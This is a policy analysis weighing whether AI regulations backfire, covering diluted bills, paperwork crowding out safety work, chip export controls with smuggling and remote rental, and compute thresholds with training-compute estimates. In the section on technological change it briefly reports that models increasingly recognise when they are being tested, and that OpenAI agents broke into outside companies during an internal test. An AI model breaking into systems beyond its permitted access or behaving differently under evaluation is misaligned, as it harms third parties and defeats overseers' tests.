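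Legislators rarely pass a bill as its supporters wrote it. Opponents ask for exemptions, lower penalties or a later start date, and sponsors agree to win votes. Supporters may keep repeating a forecast they made for the original text.

In the game, a compromise that dilutes a law can be worse than what either side first wanted. With an equal split, a floor of 1 on the specialist doubles safety. Reducing the floor to 0.4 leaves safety lower than it would be with no law, and a floor of 0.3 does nothing.

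According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier-model laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws work mostly by giving people information, so someone who expected a state law to stop dangerous releases would need to make a new forecast of their effects.

Supporters often accept a weaker bill as a first step. Dickens found only inconclusive evidence on whether this works. The most rigorous was a 1983 review of experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who grant a small request become more likely to grant a large one. The effect sometimes ran the other way, and legislatures may behave differently from individuals. Dickens also points out that endorsing a weak bill does little harm when no stronger bill is competing with it, but a long campaign for it takes time that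 advocates could spend on stronger measures.

Dilution is the easiest response to catch early, because each draft is public. Advocates can look for amendments that remove something their forecast depends on, such as the penalty or the inspectors' budget. It is also suspicious when a company drops its opposition after an amendment but doesn't expect to change its practices.

### Paperwork in place of safety work

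The post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* consists of four short fictional stories. In the first, Alice works on a company's safety team and fears that its new model has dangerous capabilities that the standard checks missed. A regulator is holding up the release because the model has become slightly worse at recognising some people, such as those with facial tattoos. Alice's manager agrees that this hardly matters, but tells her to work only on this problem or lose her job.

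This happens only if the law requires the wrong work and the company doesn't hire more people. The second condition is plausible in the short run because experienced safety researchers are scarce. Amodei describes the same problem when he complains about rigid lists of requirements, though he runs a company that bears the cost of complying.

Anthropic's own safety policy offers some indirect evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a third version of its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, which moved away from hard commitments. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky expected this to upset some people. He thinks hard commitments can stop a company from talking itself out of precautions, but can also lock it into poor priorities. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI judged that it was better to be honest about constraints than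 to keep promises the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company dropped a commitment because it was badly aimed or because it was inconvenient, and a law is harder to drop in either case.

The most direct sign of displacement is a change in how safety staff spend their time. If they spend fewer hours after a law takes effect on tests they chose themselves, the law is probably crowding out that work. Companies may not publish these figures, but officials could ask for them. Officials could also check whether the reports they receive ever lead a company to delay a release or change a product.

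### Officials and opponents

Repurposing a law usually takes a broad power and a change of priorities. Legislators let officials act on grounds such as national security because nobody can list every future danger. Later, a different official uses the same wording to act against a different target. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw two models from all users may be an example. Supporters can check a bill for this risk by asking whether officials must publish their reasons and whether a court can review them quickly. Once the law is in force, the early sign of repurposing is that its first uses have little to do with the dangers legislators discussed.

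Opponents can organise before there is any law. In July 2026, amid talk that the US government might limit open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing such limits. Masnick (2026) reported for Techdirt that most of the AI industry supported the letter. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, but their absence drew attention and they signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer that had not. A forecast that counted OpenAI and Google as neutral would have been out of date within a week.

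A proposal can create a new alliance, which may go on to fight other bills. A sign of this is companies that normally compete, or have no direct stake, taking the same side before anyone has published the text of a bill. Signing a letter takes little effort, so shared funding for lobbyists or election campaigns would be stronger evidence that the alliance will last.

### When the technology changes

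Laws need something officials can measure, such as a model's size, its test results or the harm it causes after release. That measure may track danger well when legislators choose it. Developers then find new ways to make models more capable, often for reasons unrelated to the law, and the measure starts to cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Tests are already losing value in this way because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

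Where accidents happen can also change. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into outside companies during an internal test, so a duty to report harm from released products would not have covered the break-ins. OpenAI told the European Union's AI regulators about the incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts that report with recent assessments that US state laws may be poorly suited to similar events.

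A regulator can check for this kind of failure every year by listing the ten most capable models and counting how many the rule covers. One uncovered model that is as capable as the covered ones is an early warning, and a serious accident that nobody had a duty to report is a later sign of the same failure.

### What stories about backfiring can establish

The other three stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* also describe responses that supporters might overlook. In one, a group that wants to run a harmless experiment to understand how models work can't get permission to use enough computing power. Defence contractors and large AI companies get permission easily because the regulator designed its forms for them. In another, the United States shuts down its AI companies out of fear, and researchers move abroad. Within four years, the technology has returned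 to its previous level in countries that care less about safety. In the last, a licensing law eliminates useful open-weight models, and three AI companies then come to produce more than half of everything the country manufactures.

The writer calls these archetypes rather than predictions and says that some can't happen together. For example, a law that closes the largest AI companies won't also make them rich. But the writer strongly expects more than one of the underlying patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. The writer gives little evidence for this, mentioning the ethics boards that review research on people and making a claim about NEPA's exemptions for oil and gas much like the one Tabarrok overstated.

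One reader replied that aircraft manufacturing shows two or three of the same patterns, yet flying is probably safer with regulation than without it. The writer answered that people disagree far more about what makes AI safe than about what makes an aircraft safe, so AI rules are more likely to preserve a mistaken view. That is a fair reason to expect worse results for AI than for aviation, but it doesn't show that the results would be worse than having no rules, which is what the post's title predicts.

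The writer also had a more modest aim, which was to help people in the field imagine how AI policy could go wrong. They find this harder than imagining how AI could go wrong because they have read fewer stories about it. The stories help with this, but they don't show how large the effects they describe would be, and adding more stories doesn't make the total effect larger. Someone could write four equally believable stories in which a rule does more good than its supporters expected, as the American sulphur programme did.

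Claims about real events need the same scrutiny. According to the subtitle of Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), fear of superintelligence has led to decisions that make AI "less transparent and more consolidated". To judge whether those decisions have made AI less safe, a reader would need to know how much transparency the public has lost. The reader would also need to decide whether consolidation is bad for safety, since Barnett and Scher think that having more frontier developers would make a pause harder to arrange.

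The story about researchers moving abroad is the easiest to turn into a forecast. A complete ban eliminates the risk from the developers it covers, so if their work is twice as risky abroad, more than half of it would have to move for the ban to do more harm than good. If it is three times as risky, more than a third would have to move. In the story, practically all of the work moves within four years, and safety research done in the meantime turns out to be useless.

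## Judging export controls on AI chips

US export controls on AI chips have been in force since October 2022, longer than any other major rule that AI safety advocates support. In that time, companies have redesigned products, smuggled chips, and rented access to chips abroad, and the Chinese government has responded with new policies. The controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, though by much less than one would expect from reading the rules. It is less clear whether they will still do so in ten years, and even less clear whether they have made anyone safer.

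### What supporters forecast

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the original rules on 7 October 2022, restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), officials had relied on "scaling laws", the observed tendency of models to improve with larger training runs. If that tendency held, a country short of chips would fall behind in AI.

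Three weeks before the rules came out, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the new policy towards parts of China's technology industry as "strangling with an intent to kill". Neither said how large the lead would be or when to check it. The argument that fewer chips lead to weaker Chinese models, then to a longer American lead, and then to safer AI has less evidence behind it at each step.

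### Chips that fit the limits

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits at once. One was for computing performance, which officials calculate by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The result is now called total processing performance, or TPP, and the limit was 4,800. The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, which dominates the market, had a chip called the A100 that performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

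312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 exceeded the performance limit and reached the limit for data exchange. Nvidia kept its computing performance the same, slowed its connections to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result to China as the A800. It did the same with its next chip, the H100, to make the H800. Slower connections hinder training because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, but engineers can reduce the delay with clever software.

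In October 2023, BIS banned both chips by dropping the connection test. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the new rule required a licence for a chip with its performance density.

| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Status in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal until the October 2023 rule |
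| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Legal until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | By licence, after a December 2025 decision |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing performance, which makes it a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster than the H100's. When a model answers a user, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so the H20 is good at running trained models.

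Officials also misjudged what Chinese factories could do. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a pattern of underestimating how well China could work around technical thresholds. The 2022 rules aimed to keep Chinese factories from advancing beyond the 14- or 16-nanometre generation of chips (a smaller number means a more advanced process). By September 2023, Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC lacked the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it used older ones and built up each fine pattern in several exposures. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had used the same technique for its own early 7-nanometre chips, so officials could have anticipated SMIC's approach.

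### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Companies that couldn't buy restricted chips legally could smuggle them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the production and destination of AI chips, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. The estimate excludes the chips Nvidia designed to fit the rules (Patel, Doug and colleagues, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, 2026). An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 1.5 gigawatts is enough to run a little over a million of them.

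That estimate depends on private data. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports it with public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment by value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Most of this gap could be innocent. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines contain AI chips because shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and they put the value for 2026 at $11 billion or more. A high price is good evidence of an AI server, but it can't show whether the chips were restricted.

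Smuggling was also hard to deny by the end of 2026, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied it for years. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* contrasts his earlier certainty with his answers to nearly 12 hours of questioning by House members on 1 December, which were mostly "I do not recall" or "I don't know". Curi (2026), in *Willful blindness*, reported that the top House Republican said Huang had "recanted". Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, went further than the evidence, since the committee's summary was that Huang had seen reports of smuggling "and that he did not deny it", which is not an admission that Nvidia took part.

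Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, and largely legal. The controls restricted where chips could be sent, so a Chinese company could use the internet to train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American officials suspect of smuggling, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

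Smuggling chips and renting them are both forms of substitution, and they made the controls less effective than supporters had forecast. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes a defender of the controls, Sanders, who thinks they still impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese developers even with this much smuggling. That is plausible, since smugglers charge for the risk and developers who rent chips depend on owners whom Washington can pressure.

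### The H200 approvals

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has the same computing performance as the H100 and more memory. Supporters of the controls warned that the sales would give away much of the American lead. Nvidia and its allies in the administration argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

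Both sides assumed that China would buy the chips. Beijing had already discouraged firms from buying the H20, and it also urged them to use domestic chips instead of the H200. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) describes a report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had since stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it held some American licences.

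Beijing's refusal counts against the claim that American controls alone push China towards self-sufficiency, since China kept pursuing it when Washington loosened them. The controls may still have contributed, because a government that has seen a supplier cut off one chip after another has good reason to distrust an offer of the next. The forecast that renewed sales would restore China's dependence on Nvidia was largely wrong.

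### The November 2026 rule

US officials began studying the rental market closely after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. A new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

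Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the details. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP. In terms of Nvidia's H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is a low limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the limit. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Advanced chips need a licence to enter Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories such as TSMC's.

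The earlier controls suggest how companies will try to get around this one. An operator could spread a Chinese customer's work over many sites with 700 chips each. BIS anticipated this and counts sites together if operators link them to work as a unit, but inspectors will have to establish which sites are linked. A larger gap, Nanos and colleagues point out, is that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If Chinese demand starts to appear there, or in contracts just below 12 million TPP, companies are again switching to what the rule doesn't cover.

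The early effects were large. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term data-centre capacity target of 20 gigawatts. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served TikTok's owner, ByteDance. At least two companies that build Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to the region. Moonshot warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months.

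Some of these effects may fade. The big companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before deciding how much money to move. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had fallen behind schedule on its next model, but the rule may not be the cause. Reuters reported the delay only days after the rule took effect, and Chinese companies were already short of overseas capacity. A company with a late model also has an incentive to blame Washington. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors, "It sets everyone back in China." His statement is more credible because investors did not want to hear it.

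Lau was referring mainly to training. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reported that Tencent's chief strategy officer saw no impact on the company's cloud business, which mostly runs existing models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. This should encourage anyone who wants to delay more capable Chinese models, but those who hoped to limit how widely China uses AI should expect less from export controls.

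### How much computing power China loses

A rough estimate of the delay is possible from published figures. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tighter controls, projected that Chinese firms would have overseas access to the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Kok and colleagues also quote an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, who puts the overseas share at about 30% now. The Institute expected it to be about a third by the end of 2027. Those shares imply the totals:

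end of 2026: 1.0 million ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3 million

end of 2027: 2.8 million ÷ 0.33 ≈ 8.4 million

If the rule removed all the rented chips and nothing replaced them, China would end 2027 with 5.6 million instead of 8.4 million. The projections show its non-rented stock growing about 2.4-fold that year, from 2.3 million to 5.6 million. At that pace, China would reach 8.4 million five or six months later.

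The delay could easily be longer. The rest of the stock includes imported Nvidia chips, which have stopped arriving legally, and chips from TSMC, which has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. Rented chips also tend to be the best ones, so losing them may hurt training more than losing the same number of other chips. Any access the new rule fails to block would shorten the delay. Five months is still a useful figure to remember when a politician describes a door slamming shut, as the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee did in December (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

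The same totals allow a rough estimate of smuggling. If rented and smuggled chips are almost half of 3.3 million, as Grunewald estimates, and one million are rented, then up to about 650,000 are smuggled. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts implies more than a million. The estimates differ by nearly a factor of two, which is unsurprising for an illegal trade, but both are too large to ignore and too small to make the controls pointless. The Chinese government also imposed a sizeable restriction on its own companies in 2026 by holding back 600,000 H200s, which would have added nearly a fifth to China's total.

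None of this supports the claim that the controls have increased China's computing power so far. Chinese companies had the money to buy more chips. Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was more than six times its level a year earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips.

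### What DeepSeek's efficiency shows

Critics who say the controls backfired usually cite DeepSeek. In January 2025, its models came close to the best American ones, and the company reported very low training costs. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because scarcity forced engineers to be more efficient. Chatham House makes a milder argument. It grants that the controls limit Chinese computing power but credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data.

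DeepSeek is a poor test of strict controls because it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and which compute as fast as H100s. The widely cited cost of $5.6 million covers the final training run, at an assumed rental price, but not the earlier research and experiments. The 2022 limit on connection speed between chips did prove a weak obstacle, since DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that hid much of the delay.

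They might not have written it if they had been able to buy H100s, so the controls probably did cause some of the efficiency. For that to amount to an acceleration, the gain has to outweigh the lost chips:

effective training power = computing power × efficiency

If the controls leave a Chinese developer with half the chips it would otherwise have, the shortage would have to make the developer twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been to offset the loss. Even researchers with plenty of chips are looking for ways to train models with less computing power, so the shortage can account for only part of DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek also published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips can adopt the same improvement and still have ten times the effective training power.

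So far, the controls appear to have fallen short of their goal rather than backfired. In mid-2025 AI Frontiers concluded that they had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models, and the best Chinese models still trail by months, not years. But AI Frontiers also noted that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Chinese developers built good models with limited hardware, and it is reasonable to think that with more hardware they would have built better models, or more of them.

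### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

The more serious backfire claim concerns the long term. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's response as an all-out effort to end its dependence on foreign chips. Lau expects the controls to "speed up" the domestic industry. If they are right, the controls delay China by a few years but leave the United States with a permanent competitor that it can't cut off.

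A ban on foreign chips raises Chinese firms' share of the market even if their output never changes, so Nvidia's falling share in China is weak evidence that the controls have increased Chinese production. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and the Hutong analyst puts it at 55% for 2025 as a whole. In an invented market, Nvidia sells 80 chips and Chinese firms sell 20. A control cuts Nvidia's sales to 20, and the Chinese firms respond by selling 30. Their share triples from 20% to 60%, while the country's supply falls by half. The useful measure is how many more chips Chinese firms make because of the controls, which in this example is 10.

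Output has grown faster than American officials expected. In 2025 they told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The market research firm IDC later counted about 800,000 Huawei AI cards shipped in China. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Huawei could also draw on a stockpile. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company had illegally obtained more than two million chips for Huawei from TSMC by 2024. Even so, anyone who relied on the official figure would have badly underestimated the supply.

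SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, is the main constraint. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, that SMIC's monthly capacity for chips of all kinds rose about 10% in the year to September 2026, from 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers. SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Tao quotes an industry expert who says the most advanced lithography machines are a remaining bottleneck.

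The United States restricts both AI chips and the machines used to make them. Controls on chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while controls on the machines make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to produce chips. Critics who say the controls build up China's chip industry are usually describing only the effect of the chip controls. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had had unrestricted access to the machines. But the October 2022 rules can't be credited with preventing this, because Washington had already persuaded the Netherlands by 2019 to block China's purchase of the most advanced lithography machines.

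The baseline also includes China's existing effort to make its own chips. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal in 2015. Huawei launched its first large AI training chip in 2019. This policy predates the controls, but the controls gave Chinese chip designers more customers. Tencent and Alibaba had preferred Nvidia chips for good commercial reasons, and their orders will now help fund better Chinese designs. The controls caused some of the growth in Huawei's sales, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

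The benefit to China still looks some years away. Alibaba expects production of its own chips to increase in 2027 or 2028. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. They expect the Huawei centre to remain far behind until at least 2028.

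How much those years matter depends on when the most dangerous systems arrive. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* raises the question of whether officials should expect transformative AI within two or three years or only after a decade or more. If it takes a decade or more, China has time to build its own supply chain, and the delay comes too early to matter. A Brookings commentary of February 2026 argued against the controls on the premise that AI progress was slow, which is now outdated. Todd's scoring showed that progress in 2026 outran most experts' forecasts, so the years in which the controls are strongest now seem more likely to be important. This removes one of the better reasons for expecting the controls to fail, though they may still fail.

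### Lead time, or a reason to race

Safety advocates can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about the policy. In its scenarios for 2028, published in May 2026, Anthropic treats the controls as a source of lead time and leverage. The researcher Zilan Qian thinks they spur a race and hinder cooperation with China. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, defends the controls.

The argument from lead time works only if American companies use their lead to be more cautious, but Dickens conceded that most of the pressure on them comes from one another. Supporters would have a much stronger case if they could name a developer that tested a model for longer because China was further behind. Amodei's plan to slow the pace and keep the controls could work if a law bound all the American companies. Without such a law, a six-month lead may only let the leading company earn more.

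Export controls give Beijing a reason to agree to a verified slowdown only if Washington would relax them in return. But Washington could also relax them in exchange for minerals or farm exports, and a president who let Nvidia sell H200s for a share of the revenue might well do so. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and neither leads automatically to a safety agreement. The controls also provide less leverage as Chinese chips improve.

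Qian's side can point to how both governments talk. China's Commerce Ministry opposed the November rule as interference in normal trade, and Beijing called it "economic coercion". The Senate committee's chairman opened the December hearing by saying there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a government that already sees AI as a contest will both restrict chips and talk this way. China would probably be trying to catch up even without the controls.

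Some modest cooperation has also survived the export controls. China signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, two weeks after BIS banned the A800 and H800. A year later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. These agreements are evidence that talks can continue under export controls. But they required little of either country, so they don't show whether China would accept a more demanding agreement, such as a limit on training runs, with a rival that was also restricting its chips.

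Unlike the older controls, the remote-access rule could make Chinese computing harder for outsiders to oversee. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, an American ally or partner can inspect the hardware and Washington can arrange to switch it off. Outsiders lose both options once the company moves to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. An advocate who wants a pause or a treaty that governments can verify might therefore prefer licensed renting, with reports on large training runs, to a ban. The rule lets BIS grant licences, and their number and conditions could matter more for safety than the 12 million limit. An advocate who mainly wants China to have less computing power would want BIS to refuse nearly all licences.

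### Satellites and encryption

An older export control is often cited as a warning. In 1999, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress had commercial satellites regulated as weapons. Foreign buyers then needed the State Department's permission even for many ordinary parts. European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American components, so that they could sell them freely and launch them on Chinese rockets. The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from roughly three-fifths in the late 1990s to about two-fifths within a few years. The telecoms market collapsed at the same time, so the decline can't all be blamed on the rule, but Congress concluded that the rule had gone too far and allowed officials to relax it from 2013.

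ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) warns of a similar result for chips. It accepts that the US should keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese military, but calls cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". The comparison is weaker than it looks because satellite buyers could turn immediately to capable European suppliers, whereas Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, and the companies that make the best chips and chipmaking machines are in places that cooperate with the US, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. The satellite case becomes more relevant if those partners stop cooperating or if Huawei has chips to spare for export.

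Export limits on encryption had a side effect that outlasted them. For most of the 1990s, American companies could export software only if its encryption was weak enough for intelligence agencies to break, so developers built a weak "export" mode into products that also had a strong one. The government dropped most of these limits by 2000, but the weak mode stayed in much of the software. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked modern browsers and servers into using it. Logjam initially affected about 8% of the million most popular websites.

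Unlike selling China a slower chip, building controls into the chips themselves might create security risks for users outside China. Sanders argues that technology to verify a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels, and several bills in Congress would require it. It would probably be better than trade statistics at finding smuggled servers. But chips in data centres across America and its allies would also have the feature for as long as they ran, and a mechanism that let officials disable a chip remotely would be a much more attractive target for hackers than one that only reported its location.

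## Judging compute thresholds

Compute thresholds attach legal duties to large training runs but, unlike export controls, don't limit how much computing power developers can use. Their supporters expect the dangerous models to be the ones above the threshold. That was a reasonable expectation in 2023, and the most capable models still come from companies with enormous amounts of compute. But by early 2025, a Chinese model close to the frontier had used only a third of the compute that triggers the European Union's strictest duties.

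### What the laws count

Compute had been a good predictor of capability. Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will need before training, because they have to reserve the chips, while capability can't be tested until the model exists. Large runs cost so much that a high threshold leaves out universities and startups without needing a special exemption for them. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security put the price of 10²⁶ operations at about $155 million in 2024, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review.

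| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training runs, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
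| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan, take reasonable care, be able to shut the model down, hire auditors | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
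| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. New York's legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act that used the cost of compute, as SB 1047 had. Before the law was final, Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the cost test with California's combination of compute and revenue. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

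SB 1047 would have required the most of American developers, but *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) points out that the bill's "reasonable care" standard largely restated what negligence law already requires. The laws that passed mainly require disclosure, so even a perfect threshold would only determine which companies must publish their plans.

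The executive order's main threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, may never have applied to a model that the public could use. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to exceed it is xAI's Grok-3, which came out a month after Trump revoked the order. The order also covered training runs in progress, so it could still have given officials some early warning.

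### Estimating a training run

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

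A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta's Llama 3 70B, which Epoch AI lists among models just under the EU's threshold, was trained with 63% of the threshold's compute. Meta could have trained the same model on almost 24 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold. Its 405-billion-parameter model used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, nearly four times the threshold.

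Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer publishes both numbers, and many don't. In those cases, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Llama 3 70B at 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the actual figure was below it. A regulator therefore has to rely on the developer's own records, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that companies do not always track the exact figure.

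### Whether compute still tracks danger

An average error of 2.2 also means that, among ordinary language models of the same period, compute and test scores went together fairly closely. The relationship is much looser between models from different years. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so *N* in the formula is 37 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

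6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is more than six times the figure for DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later and was the better model. The calculation used for V3 gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025. So two of the Chinese developers that most worried Washington were training strong models with about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

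Better algorithms explain much of this. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes with some sympathy. Hooker was right about the direction of change, but her forecast includes no date and no way to measure failure. Many forecasts in favour of thresholds also lack both.

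Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, takes even less compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming tests. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the original. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them added about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02%. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared small models at equal compute and found that training on worked reasoning became more efficient at around seven billion parameters. It also reports that at these sizes distillation usually beats reinforcement learning while using far less compute.

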